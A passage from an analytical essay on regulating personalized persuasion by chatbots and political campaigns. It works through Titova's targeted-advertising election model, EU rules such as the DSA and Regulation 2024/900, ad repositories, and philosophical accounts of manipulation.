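Defenders of per-output rules have a good reply. A regulator could write one reference answer r(q) for each question and require f(p, q) = r(q). An inspector could then check each output against the reference without comparing users. Any deterministic system that obeys the simplest cross-user rule already has a reference answer, since it gives everyone the same answer to each question. The regulator merely specifies it in advance. California does something similar in print when it sends voters an official guide with arguments for and against each ballot measure.

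A reference answer ends all personalization. A resident who asks what the congestion charge will cost her gets the same figure as everyone else, even if the system has data on how often she drives. But the simplest cross-user rule has the same effect, so supporters of cross-user rules can't object to reference answers on this ground unless they propose a looser rule.

They can, for example, let the answer depend on a few permitted attributes, such as the user's language and how often she drives. If g(p) stands for those attributes, the rule becomes f(p, q) = f(p′, q) whenever g(p) = g(p′). The regulator could then provide a separate reference answer for each combination of permitted attributes. That's manageable for one ballot measure in two languages, but not for a general chatbot, which gets questions nobody has written down before.

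A cross-user rule also spares the regulator from deciding what the right answer is. The sender chooses the answer, and the regulator checks only that people with the same permitted attributes get the same one. But a sender can comply by giving everyone the same slanted answer, so a cross-user rule can supplement rules on truth and balance but not replace them.

### An election that only a targeting candidate can win

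The logical argument shows that rules on single outputs leave open which message each user gets, but it doesn't show that anyone is worse off as a result. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) analyses a model in which voters are worse off.

Policy outcomes lie on a line from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the status quo is at 0. A challenger wants to replace it with a policy whose outcome is x. He knows x, but voters know only that every point on the line is equally likely. Each voter has a favourite point v, and her loss from an outcome is the square of its distance from v. In Titova's main example, left voters' favourite point is −0.2, right voters' is 0.4, and the challenger needs votes from both groups to win. For instance, 40% of voters might be on the left and 40% on the right, while the other 20% like the status quo best and always vote to keep it.

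The challenger cares only about winning. He can tell voters that x lies in any range that contains it, so his messages can be vague but not false.

A voter who approves outcome x instead of the status quo gains v² − (v − x)², which equals 2vx − x². If voters knew x, left voters would approve outcomes between −0.4 and 0, and right voters would approve outcomes between 0 and 0.8, so 0 is the only outcome both groups would approve.

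If everyone gets the same message, everyone has the same belief about x, and a voter's expected gain from approving is 2v·E[x] − E[x²]. E[x²] is positive unless x is certain to be 0, so left voters, whose v is negative, approve only if E[x] is below 0, and right voters approve only if it is above 0. No single message can win over both groups, so the challenger's chance of winning is 0%.

Now suppose he can write to each group separately. Left voters like outcomes between −0.4 and 0. He can stretch this range to the right, adding outcomes they dislike, until the bad ones cancel the good ones. The integral of −0.4x − x² is 0.0107 from −0.4 to 0 and −0.0107 from 0 to 0.2. A left voter who learns only that x is in [−0.4, 0.2] is therefore indifferent, and in the model an indifferent voter approves.

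For right voters, he extends the range [0, 0.8] left to −0.4. The integral of 0.8x − x² is 0.0853 over [0, 0.8] and −0.0853 over [−0.4, 0]. These cancel, so right voters will approve if they learn only that x is in [−0.4, 0.8].

The challenger tells left voters whether x is in [−0.4, 0.2] and tells right voters whether it is in [−0.4, 0.8]. Both groups approve if x is between −0.4 and 0.2. That range covers 0.6 of a line of length 2, so his chance of winning is 30%.

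If he swapped the two messages, both groups would vote no. A right voter who learned only that x was in [−0.4, 0.2] would expect to lose 0.12 by approving, and a left voter who learned only that it was in [−0.4, 0.8] would expect to lose 0.24. Any test of the messages alone would give the same result before and after the swap.

### More extreme voters

If right voters move from 0.4 to 0.5, they dislike the status quo more and will approve after learning only that x is in [−0.5, 1]. The challenger can now also use outcomes between −0.5 and −0.4. Left voters would narrowly reject these outcomes if they knew x, but they dislike them less than outcomes near 0.2. The challenger therefore adds them to the left voters' range and drops some of the outcomes near 0.2. The message to left voters becomes [−0.5, 0.179], and his chance of winning rises to 33.96%.

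The table also includes another of Titova's examples, in which left voters stay at −0.15 while right voters become steadily more extreme.

| Left voters' favourite | Right voters' favourite | Challenger wins if x is between | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 and 0.2 | 30% |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.179 | 33.96% |
| −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.15 and 0.15 | 15% |
| −0.15 | 0.25 | −0.25 and 0.15 | 20% |
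| −0.15 | 0.35 | −0.35 and 0.144 | 24.7% |
| −0.15 | 0.50 | −0.410 and 0.110 | 26.0% |

As right voters move further right, the challenger wins more often, and the outcomes he wins with shift left. Right voters who are very unhappy with the status quo will take a chance on a wider range of alternatives, including some that are worse for them. In the last row, the challenger has reached the widest range that left voters will accept, so he would gain nothing if right voters became even more extreme.

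### The two theorems

Titova proves that with a public message, the challenger has no chance if and only if neither left voters alone nor right voters alone can decide the election. Titova also proves that with targeted messages, he has no chance if and only if every winning coalition includes voters who like the status quo best.

The median voter has half the electorate on either side of her. Under simple majority rule, the challenger can win by targeting but not with a public message when she likes the status quo best but voters who share that preference are not a majority. This is surprising, because median voter theorems imply that nothing can beat a status quo at the median voter's favourite point. If the median voter is to the left or right of the status quo, the challenger can win with a public message. If voters who like the status quo best are a majority, he can't win at all.

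In this model, a challenger with a given x who campaigns publicly must send every voter the same message, which is the simplest cross-user rule. The rule lowers his chance of winning from as much as 30% to zero.

### Who loses when he wins

Every win leaves one side with an outcome it would have rejected if it had known x. Right voters would have rejected any outcome between −0.4 and 0, and left voters any outcome between 0 and 0.2. Voters who like the status quo best lose in both cases. In the electorate of 40%, 20% and 40%, an informed majority of 60% would have voted no every time.

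Right voters lose the most. Across all the outcomes with which the challenger wins, left voters' gains and losses cancel out, while right voters lose an average of 0.12 on top of the 0.16 they already lose under the status quo. Right voters approved because x might have been as high as 0.8. But left voters reject any x above 0.2, so the challenger never wins with the outcomes that made the gamble attractive to right voters.

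These voters are wary receivers, meaning that they know the challenger's strategy and draw the correct conclusions from his messages. In the election model of Hoffmann and colleagues, wary voters benefit when candidates select what to show them. In that model, though, voters' preferences are independent of one another, while Titova's two groups want opposite things. Being wary ensures that a voter's choice is reasonable given the message she received, but it doesn't stop the challenger from combining two reasonable choices into a result that most voters would have rejected.

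### Why the messages have to be true

The tactic works only because voters can trust the messages. If the challenger could say anything, he would tell both groups what they needed to hear even if x were 0.9. Voters would realise this and ignore him, and his chance of winning would be 0% again. Economists call claims that anyone can make without penalty and nobody can verify cheap talk, and Titova notes that targeted cheap talk can't swing these elections. A regulator who made every claim verifiable and did nothing else would therefore give the challenger a chance he didn't have before.

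Real voters don't ignore every claim they can't check, so this result doesn't justify tolerating lies. It also depends on policy having only one dimension. In a 2015 model by Schnakenberg, which Titova cites, policy has several dimensions, and a sender whose claims can't be checked does better by speaking to voters privately, because he can talk to each about a different dimension.

### How much depends on the assumptions

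The 30% figure is the most the challenger can achieve. The game has many equilibria, and in some of them voters assume the worst about any vague message and he has no chance of winning.

In the model, only the challenger targets voters. Earlier work that Titova cites finds that if both candidates can target voters on equal terms, all the information comes out and voters choose as if they knew everything. An incumbent who responds only with public messages doesn't have this effect. The danger therefore comes from one side having better data or tools. A chatbot operator with a stake in a policy is in a similar position if nobody else is talking to the same users about it.

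Voters in the model also don't see each other's messages. If they did, both groups would have the same information, and targeting would achieve no more than a public message. Titova therefore recommends publishing all campaign advertisements. Campaigns have long addressed groups separately. In 1960, John F. Kennedy's campaign distributed two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights, known as "the blue bomb", to African American churches. Readers can pass a pamphlet on to others, but a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader.

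Titova also assumes that voters care about which option they vote for, whether or not it wins. This is reasonable in a large election, where one vote almost never decides the result. If voters cared only about the result, a right voter would realise that her vote matters only if left voters also approve, which means that x is no higher than 0.2. Such values are bad for her on average, so she would vote no. Titova shows that the challenger's chance falls to zero in this case, but that he keeps some chance if voters care even slightly about expressing a view.

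The challenger also knows which groups he needs. If he is unsure, he may do better by focusing on the group most likely to decide the election by itself, and he may lose the other group by telling this one what it needs to hear.

### Would a rule against vagueness be enough?

The challenger needs to be vague to win by targeting, and a strict enough rule on single messages could forbid vagueness without any comparison between voters. If every message had to state x exactly, all voters would be fully informed and he could no longer win this way.

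A looser limit on vagueness would help less. Suppose no message could give a range wider than 0.2, a tenth of the line. The challenger could tell left voters that x was between −0.109 and 0.091 and right voters that it was between −0.096 and 0.104. Both groups would approve whenever x was in both ranges, so he would still have about a 9% chance of getting approval from both.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, explain why voters often don't punish vagueness on their own when the choice is yes or no. If a buyer can choose any quantity, a seller with a good product wants to prove exactly how good it is, because the buyer will buy a little more each time her opinion of it improves. Sellers with slightly worse products then have the same reason to reveal their quality, and so on down the line. If the buyer can only buy or refuse, a seller with a very good product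 gains nothing by distinguishing it from a mediocre one if the buyer would buy anyway.

A rule against vagueness would also help where a cross-user rule wouldn't, because a public message can exploit vagueness too. In another of Titova's examples, the challenger needs only left voters, whose favourite point is −0.3. If they know x, he wins 30% of the time. If he tells everyone only whether x is between −0.82 and 0.22, he wins 52% of the time.

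But precision closes the gap only when the messages concern a single fact. The arguments about the congestion charge can all be exact, and the operator can still choose which ones each resident hears. Requiring every message to cover every important consideration would prevent that, but it would have much the same drawback as a reference answer. Residents would get nearly identical replies, and someone would have to decide which considerations were important. Real candidates also can't state a policy's outcome exactly, because they don't know it.

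### When everyone gets the same message

Sending everyone the same message doesn't always prevent manipulation. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in *Persuading Voters*, study a sender who can influence an election "only by deciding who gets to know what". The sender commits to a rule for releasing information before learning the facts, and voters know the rule.

In their example, there are three voters and three equally likely states of the world, A, B and C. The sender's candidate is worth 1 to the first voter in state A, to the second in state B and to the third in state C, and −1 to each voter in the other two states. The rival is always worth −1/4 to everyone. Without any information about the state, each voter expects −1/3 from the sender's candidate and votes for the rival. If all three voters know the state, the sender's candidate gets only one vote.

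The sender instead publicly rules out one false state. If the true state is A, it might announce "not B". Voters then consider A and C equally likely. The first and third voters expect 0 from the sender's candidate, which is better than −1/4, and the candidate wins by two votes to one. The same happens in every state, so a true public statement turns certain defeat into certain victory. Titova's challenger couldn't do this, because no shared belief would make both left and right voters approve.

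Private messages give this kind of sender an advantage, since a sender who can speak privately can still tell everyone the same thing. They also make the best strategy much easier to find. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently calculate the best private scheme for an election in which the candidate needs a fixed number of votes, but that even approximating the best public scheme is intractable. The intractability result is about the hardest cases, however, and a campaign may be satisfied with a scheme that is good but not the best.

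A rule about answers to the same question also doesn't cover whom a campaign contacts. Eldar and Hidir (2025) model campaigns that target groups on social media and find that, with some empirically estimated parameters, the best strategy is to target groups that favour the opponent. A cross-user rule for advertising would have to cover both the people who saw an advertisement and those who didn't.

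In a laboratory experiment with 432 people, reported in *Microtargeting and voters’ unawareness*, van Gils, Müller and Prüfer found that a ban on targeting can make matters worse if messages can be false. In each round, an interest group knew which of two states was true and sent messages to two majority voters and one minority voter, who wanted the opposite of what the majority wanted. The group had a two-thirds chance of sharing the majority's interests and otherwise shared the minority's.

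In theory, a ban on separate messages helps the minority voter. A group on the majority's side can no longer mislead her without also misleading its own supporters, so she gets better information. She uses it to vote against what most voters want, which makes the result less efficient in the experimenters' sense. In the experiment, the ban alone had adverse effects. Telling voters which side the interest group was on improved their collective decisions with or without the ban, but only the two measures together curbed the group's influence.

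## The view that user data should be limited or all messages published

A cross-user rule directly restricts the sender's choice of messages. Limiting the sender's data, or requiring senders to publish every message, would make that choice less powerful without restricting it. The European Union has adopted both remedies for advertising.

### What the operator can do with less data

Suppose half the city's residents weigh the arguments about the congestion charge as Ana does and half as Ben does. The operator who favours the charge has to guess which kind each resident is, and is right with probability a. For a resident who seems to be like Ana, the best argument for the charge is the one about air, which raises support by 6a + 1(1 − a) = 1 + 5a points on average. If a is at most 0.75, the least damaging argument against the charge is the one about shops, which lowers support by 2 points.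 If a is higher, it is the one about cameras, which lowers support by 5 − 4a points on average. The average resident's support therefore rises by 5a − 1 points in the first case and by 9a − 4 points in the second.

| How often the operator guesses correctly | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| 50% | +1.5 |
| 60% | +2.0 |
| 75% | +2.75 |
| 90% | +4.1 |
| 100% | +5.0 |

At 50% accuracy, the operator is guessing and does no better than by sending everyone the same message. A limit on data that cut accuracy from 100% to 75% would remove nearly two-thirds of what tailoring adds. The same limit would hamper a friendly sender, who needs to know about Ana's asthma and her car to pick the two arguments that matter most to her.

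### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, restricts advertising based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as her health, interests or behaviour. Article 26(3) of the DSA bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions, which EU law gives extra protection. Article 28(2) bans all advertisements based on profiling for users whom the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. Both bans apply even if the user consents.

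The first ban depends on the kind of data, not on how much it helps a sender persuade. An advertiser couldn't use Ana's asthma, which is health data, or Ben's dislike of surveillance if it reveals a political opinion, but it could use her drive to work and his children's school. If most drivers in the city resembled Ana and most parents resembled Ben, those two facts would help the advertiser persuade them nearly as much as the banned ones.

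The DSA also covers recommender systems, the software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees. Article 38, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large platforms and search engines to provide, for each recommender system, "at least one option" that doesn't use profiling. The law firm Freshfields puts the threshold for these services at 45 million monthly users.

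Users still have to find the option and choose it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling once they had picked it. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to free it from having to offer the option. The court dismissed the case that November.

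Ana's chatbot mostly falls outside these rules. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and spreads it to the public, and a private answer isn't spread to the public. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. If the European Commission designates a service as a very large search engine, the service must offer an option that doesn't use profiling for each of its recommender systems. But lawmakers had ranked lists in mind, and it is unclear whether choosing two arguments out of six counts as recommending. The bans on profiled advertisements apply to platforms, not search engines, and don't cover other kinds of messages.

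Very large services also have a broader duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" (EU Law Analysis, 2026). The assessment could cover what a chatbot told the whole city, although the duty sets no standard for which differences between users are acceptable.

### Political advertising since October 2025

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) sets much stricter conditions for political advertising. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It regulates how advertisements are labelled and targeted, not their content. One reason its preamble gives for restricting targeting is "fragmentation of the public debate about important societal issues", which harms the public and not only the person targeted.

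A sender of online political advertisements may not use special categories of data for profiling, even with consent. This includes inferred data, so a firm that infers from a woman's browsing that she is religious has used sensitive data, even if it is wrong about her or calls the category something else. A sender may use other personal data only if it collected the data from the person herself and she gave separate, explicit consent to their use for political advertising. It may not target anyone it knows with reasonable certainty to be at least a year below voting age. People who refuse consent must still be able to use the service. Political parties may still use subscription data to write to members and former members.

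The preamble also suggests that services let advertisers combine at most five categories of data. Five yes-or-no categories divide voters into 2⁵ = 32 groups, but the challenger in Titova's election needs only two, the voters to the left and right of the status quo. The ban on inferring political opinions is a much bigger obstacle for him.

The news site Pulse Z concludes that building a legal database of potential voters has become nearly impossible, though the outright bans contribute more to this than the consent rule does. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015), in *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet*, distinguishes laws that empower people to decide about their data from laws that protect them whatever they decide. He doubts that consent does much, because people click "OK" on almost any request, especially when they can't use a service otherwise. He argues that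 lawmakers should consider banning a practice if society is better off without it. Hoffmann and colleagues' model showed that consent rules can also leave wary buyers worse informed.

In response, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the rules applied. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop carrying advertisements there about politics, elections or social issues from early October. Both complained of legal uncertainty and of requirements that were hard to put into practice. Under the regulation, they could have stayed and shown the same political advertisements to every user in a country, but they would still have had to identify each one, label it and publish details of its sponsor.

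The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of what limits on data alone would do. They probably hurt small campaigns most, such as a tenants' group with $500 to spend. Campaigns can still publish unpaid posts, which the transparency rules don't cover. The platform's recommender system then determines who sees which post, and the platform only has to let users turn off the profiling.

An AI assistant's answer falls under the regulation only if it is political advertising. An answer counts if it comes from or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or if it is "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a legislative or regulatory process, including a local one. If a motorists' association paid a chatbot operator to turn residents against the congestion charge, the answers would probably qualify. If an operator campaigned on its own account, the transparency rules would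 not apply, because they cover services normally provided for payment. The limits on targeting would still apply, because they also cover in-house work. Neither would apply to a general assistant with no sponsor and no political aim. Authorities decide whether a message was designed to influence a vote by looking at such things as its sponsor, content, timing and audience. An answer that gives Ana one argument for the charge and one against shows little sign of such design.

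### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission proposed a new consumer law on 11 November 2026. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists "unfair personalisation" among the problems the law addresses. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the two main provisions. Article 12 would extend the DSA's bans on profiled advertisements to traders that aren't online platforms. Article 13 would ban prices personalized through profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect more data to find out whether a customer is a minor or vulnerable. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply a year after the law entered into force.

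The Commission's impact assessment favoured a more general ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation. Money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch, and companies infer such weaknesses from behaviour. A chatbot often doesn't need to infer them, because users mention them. In *Eine verpasste Chance*, Dachwitz (2026) complains that the proposal leaves consumers unprotected against tracking and the trade in their data. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from personalized prices and in their dealings with AI agents.

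The proposal covers commerce, so it wouldn't apply to a campaign about the congestion charge, but it could apply to an assistant that shops for Ana. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, an unwary buyer loses money when a seller charges her everything she expects to gain. Article 13 would help her only if she was a minor or vulnerable and the seller knew it.

### When buyers can't check the claims

In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, the seller can show only true facts, and wary buyers often gain when it knows their tastes. Gardete and Bart, in *Tailored Cheap Talk* (2018), study senders whose claims are cheap talk and find a much stronger case for privacy. When the receiver knows the sender's motives, the sender can influence her only if he isn't well informed about her preferences. He would like to know something about them, but not everything. The receiver prefers complete privacy, unless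 the sender wouldn't address her without some information.

A simplified example, not their model, produces the same pattern. A ski resort is good for either families or nightlife, and a buyer wants one or the other, with all combinations equally likely. The resort is worth 1 to her if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't, and her outside option is worth 2/3. The seller finds out what she wants with probability k. She knows k but not whether he has found out. If he has, he says the resort offers what she wants. If he hasn't, he gains nothing by lying, and the example assumes he tells the truth. When he says the resort offers what she wants, the claim is true with probability 1/(1 + k), and she accepts if that is at least 2/3.

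| Chance that the seller knows her taste (k) | Chance that a welcome claim is true | Offer accepted | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.167 |
| 25% | 80% | 62.5% | 0.083 |
| 50% | 67% | 75% | 0 |
| 75% | 57% | 0% | 0 |

The seller does best when k is 50%, and the buyer does best when it is zero. Suppose, though, that a pitch costs the seller 60% of what he earns from a sale, and he has to pay before he learns anything about her. At k = 0 he would sell only half the time, so he makes no pitch and she gains nothing. She would then want k to be 20%, which raises his chance of a sale to 60%, just enough for him to make the pitch.

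Limits on data are therefore most useful where a rule on truth is hard to enforce. An inspector can check a claim that the charge will raise money for buses, but not a claim that "on balance, this would suit you", and assistants often give the second kind of advice. The model also assumes that the receiver knows what the sender wants, but a chatbot's user often doesn't. If the seller always knew the buyer's taste and she believed him anyway, she would accept every offer, half of them would disappoint her, and she would lose 0.167 on average.

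### Publishing every message

Titova argues that the most effective way to make targeted advertising obsolete is to publish all the advertisements in a campaign. In the main example, right voters who also read the message to left voters would learn that the policy outcome x is no higher than 0.2, and would vote no. Left voters would learn nothing new and would still approve, so the challenger would get only their votes. Voters might still make mistakes because they would not know x exactly, but Titova shows that a common belief is enough for them to make the right choice collectively.

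Publishing all messages works only if enough voters learn what the other side heard. If 40% of the electorate are on the left, 40% are on the right and 20% like the status quo best, the challenger keeps his majority until three-quarters of right voters know about the message to the left. If only 27% are on each side, he loses it once about 15% of right voters know. Few voters would search an archive of the messages, but the challenger's opponent would have a strong reason to quote from it.

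Publication would also help with the congestion charge. If Ana read both her own message and Ben's, she would see the arguments about air, cameras, schools and cost, which together move her by 6 − 1 + 1 − 5 = +1 instead of +5. Ben's total would also be +1, the same as with all six arguments. Ana can benefit from reading the other message without knowing who got it, but a journalist who wants to prove that the operator tailors its messages needs to know what kind of person got each one.

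### How advertisement repositories work

The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to keep public, searchable repositories of the advertisements they show. Each entry includes the advertisement, its sponsor, who paid for it, when it ran and how many people saw it. If the advertiser targeted particular groups, the entry also includes the main criteria used to include or exclude people. Entries stay up until a year after the advertisement last ran. They must not contain personal data about the people who saw it.

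For political advertisements, Regulation 2024/900 also requires disclosure of the amount spent, the source of the money and any election involved. It provides for a single European repository where people can search advertisements from every publisher, and publishers must keep their transparency notices for seven years. Journalists, researchers and election observers can ask for the information behind an advertisement. Because many people see the same advertisement, such records could show that one went to drivers and another to parents without identifying any of them.

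Repositories leave out a good deal. Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, examined 33.8 million Facebook advertisements from before the EU rules. Advertisers were supposed to declare political advertisements, and Facebook was supposed to catch undeclared ones, but it missed 61% more of these than it caught. In the United States, 55% of the advertisements it flagged weren't political. Legal duties haven't solved the problem. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because its repository was slow to use and lacked basic information, such as an advertisement's content and who had paid for it.

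*News from the ad archive*, by Leerssen and colleagues, found that journalists used Facebook's ad library to report on campaign tactics and to expose disinformation and fake grassroots groups, but the journalists interviewed were very critical of its limitations. Access can also disappear. In September 2025 the Irish writer Liz Carolan reported that seven years of EU political advertisements had vanished from Google's political archive. Google and Meta no longer accept such advertisements in the EU, so their archives have far fewer new ones to record.

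### A chatbot that learns from the conversation

Suppose Ana tells the chatbot that she has asthma and drives to work, and asks what she should think of the charge. A ban on stored profiles empties p in the selection policy π(m | p, q), but her question q contains everything the operator needs, so a policy that depends only on q can still send her "air and cameras". The ban would at least stop the chatbot from using what she said months earlier in a conversation about inhalers, which she might not expect to affect an answer about roads.

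A law can restrict how a system uses data even if no one stores a profile. The EU's definition of profiling covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that, according to European data protection authorities, data count as personal if a firm uses them to single a person out, even without knowing her name. If the chatbot's answer were political advertising, choosing an argument because of Ana's asthma would therefore be illegal, even if the system discarded that information a second later. The rule that data must come from the person herself wouldn't stop the chatbot from using her drive to work, because she mentioned it herself. The rule requiring explicit consent would stop it, since telling a chatbot how she gets to work isn't agreeing to political targeting. But an inspector would have no database of voters to check, and might have to read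 private conversations to find evidence.

The law also couldn't simply forbid the chatbot to use what Ana says, because she mentioned her asthma to get an answer that took it into account. The principle of purpose limitation in data protection law suits this case better. It says that a firm that collects data for one purpose may not freely reuse them for another. The operator could use the fact that Ana has asthma to answer her question, but not to win her over to its side. To apply that rule, though, an inspector has to work out why the system mentioned air and left out cost, which she can't do by counting the data it used.

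Advertisements next to an answer are easier to regulate. In 2024 Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* described Microsoft's plans to base advertising in its Copilot chatbot on the whole conversation, not just the latest prompt. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. Such an advertisement has a sponsor, a beginning and an end, so a repository can list it. If a sponsor influences the wording of the answer itself, it is much harder to say what the entry should contain.

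Publishing the answers would expose the people who asked for them. Ana's answer mentions her asthma and her commute, and a few more details might identify her even without her name. If the operator removed those details, a journalist could no longer see what the answer was tailored to. People might also stop asking. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how someone who fears surveillance may hesitate to look up medical information, and publication would give users a stronger reason to hesitate. There would also be a huge number of answers to read, because a chatbot writes a new one each time.

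The operator could instead publish counts of how often each argument went to each kind of user. In the example, these counts would show that residents with asthma heard about cameras and almost never about cost. But to produce them, the operator would have to record which users have asthma, the sort of profile that limits on data are meant to prevent. The operator could publish its instructions to the model without exposing anyone. Those would reveal an order to favour the charge, but not a bias that the model had picked up in training.

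The operator could also publish the message pool, with a link to all six arguments under every answer about the charge. That exposes no user's data and requires no profiles, and if Ana followed the link, the operator's +5 would shrink to +1. But it works only when the list of arguments is fixed, and a chatbot that composes new ones for each user has no complete list to publish.

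## Whether the wrong is done to the person addressed or to the public

A link to all six arguments would help Ana, while a public archive would mainly help the operator's opponents. Which remedy matters more depends on whether tailoring wrongs Ana or the public. Telling Ana about the tailoring or asking for her consent may remedy a wrong to her, but her consent may not remedy a wrong to the public, because she can't consent on everyone else's behalf.

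Ana's case doesn't separate these possibilities, since she herself can complain that the operator left out the cost because she drives. So suppose the city puts the congestion charge to a vote, and the campaign in favour runs a chatbot. Carla has asthma, owns a shop in the centre and doesn't drive. The chatbot tells her that the charge will make the air in the centre cleaner and that shops may lose some trade. Both arguments are true, and they are the two she cares about most. A friend who worked on the campaign later explains how the chatbot chose them and lists the four it left out. Carla says she would have chosen the same two.

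### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, hold that the sender wrongs the receiver. They define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on another person's decisions. Their argument starts from autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for reasons one can endorse. A person can take an attempt to sway her into account, and resist it if she wants to, only if she knows about it. Otherwise, the other person's aims shape her decision without her having considered them.

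On this account, a true argument can be manipulative if it is picked because it fits the person. In one example, a martini lover agrees that she shouldn't drink that evening. Her friends know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though the friends steered her towards the choice she already thought was right. If the friends had instead put martinis in front of her and she had given in, they would have tempted her but not manipulated her, because she would have known what they were doing.

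Carla is a harder case. She didn't know about the selection when she read the message, so if the campaign meant to conceal it, the definition covers her. But the argument for the definition is partly that people would feel estranged from their choices if they learned that someone had secretly steered them. Carla has learned this and doesn't mind. Susser and colleagues would probably still say that the campaign manipulated her, since they hold that manipulation interferes with how a person decides, whatever she chooses. Her approval would then show only that the wrong was small.

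People's expectations also matter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that it is unclear how much a sender must reveal for an influence not to be hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets needn't explain the psychology behind them, because smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there. But the influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking. By this standard, a chatbot with the campaign's name on it hides fairly little, provided people know that such chatbots choose arguments to suit them. A general assistant working secretly for the campaign would hide much more.

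*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion article by the same three authors, defines online manipulation more narrowly, as also involving "targeting and exploiting" a person's decision-making vulnerabilities. This definition probably excludes Carla's case, since her asthma isn't a weakness of judgment. Ana has a stronger complaint, because the operator took advantage of her not knowing what it had left out.

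Other philosophers reject the idea that manipulation must be hidden. One account defines it as careless influence: the sender uses whatever works, without caring whether it gives the other person good reasons. A campaign that picked Carla's arguments purely by their predicted effect would meet this definition, even though the arguments happened to be good and even if it told her how it had picked them.

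The hidden-influence account also covers the public, but only through its members. Democratic institutions should reflect decisions that citizens have made for themselves, so covert influence on many voters threatens collective self-government. *Voter preferences, voter manipulation, voter analytics* (2019) similarly argues that the democratic value of voting depends on the voter's autonomy, which the secret ballot helps to protect. If every voter were like Carla, the public would have little to complain about on these grounds.

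### Power over many people at once

Some political philosophers think the complaint of each person addressed is too weak to explain what is wrong with automated influence. In their view, manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads to a worse choice. A single targeted message rarely changes anyone's vote, and a single vote rarely changes the result. They therefore look at the effect on the whole population.

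Suppose 51,000 residents intend to vote against the charge and 49,000 for it, and a tailored message has a 2% chance of winning over an opponent. Each opponent who receives the message will almost certainly still vote against the charge. But if the campaign reaches all 51,000, about 1,020 will change sides, enough for the charge to pass by 50,020 votes to 49,980.

On this structural view, the main objection is that a few people can sway a whole electorate without authorisation and without outsiders being able to measure what they are doing. Tailoring messages can also do harm when it fails to persuade, because residents who suspect that software is steering their neighbours have less reason to take their neighbours' arguments seriously.

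Carla's endorsement doesn't answer this objection, because she can approve of her own message but can't give the campaign permission to influence 100,000 other people. Individual consent to data use has a similar weakness, because a model trained on people who shared their data can be used to infer the traits of those who shared very little.

However, the structural objection also applies to messages that aren't tailored. A newspaper that everyone in the city reads might also win over 2% of opponents with a single editorial. An operator who sent Ana and Ben the same message could still move them by 1.5 points, compared with 5 when the messages are tailored. Tailoring strengthens the objection only to the extent that it adds to the sender's power. A regulator with enough access to supervise every answer would also gain a good deal of power.

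### A debate that everyone can hear

A third group of writers fears that citizens will no longer take part in the same debate. *The price of precision* (Barocas, 2012) is an early work on how voter microtargeting might harm the democratic process. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Online Political Microtargeting*, first published in 2018, describe a politician who promises jobless people higher monthly benefits and promises taxpayers that nobody will receive benefits for more than a year. The politician may intend to keep both promises, but each group hears only the promise it likes.

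The recipients in that example might well object if they knew, but a problem can remain even when they wouldn't. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that a party can present itself to each voter as a one-issue party, with different issues for different voters. Each voter learns where the party stands on her issue, but not how much the party cares about it.

Suppose a party has three policies, and the voters fall into three equal groups. Each group gains 3 from its favourite policy and loses 1 from each of the others. Each voter hears only about her favourite. She would still vote for the party if she knew about all three, because she would gain 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 overall. After the election, a coalition partner makes the party drop one policy. The group that wanted it now loses 2, while the other groups gain 2 each. The party can't tell from the votes which policy it has a mandate for,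 since two-thirds of voters dislike each one. A public campaign could produce the same result, but voters could at least have seen and argued about what the party put first.

The other part of the argument is that claims get tested when people who disagree with them, or know more, can hear them. Suppose the charge will make the air in the centre cleaner, as the campaign says, but will also divert lorries past a housing estate on the ring road. If everyone heard the claim about cleaner air, people on the estate would point out that their own air will get worse. But the campaign sends that claim only to people with asthma in the centre, and tells people on the estate about the buses instead.

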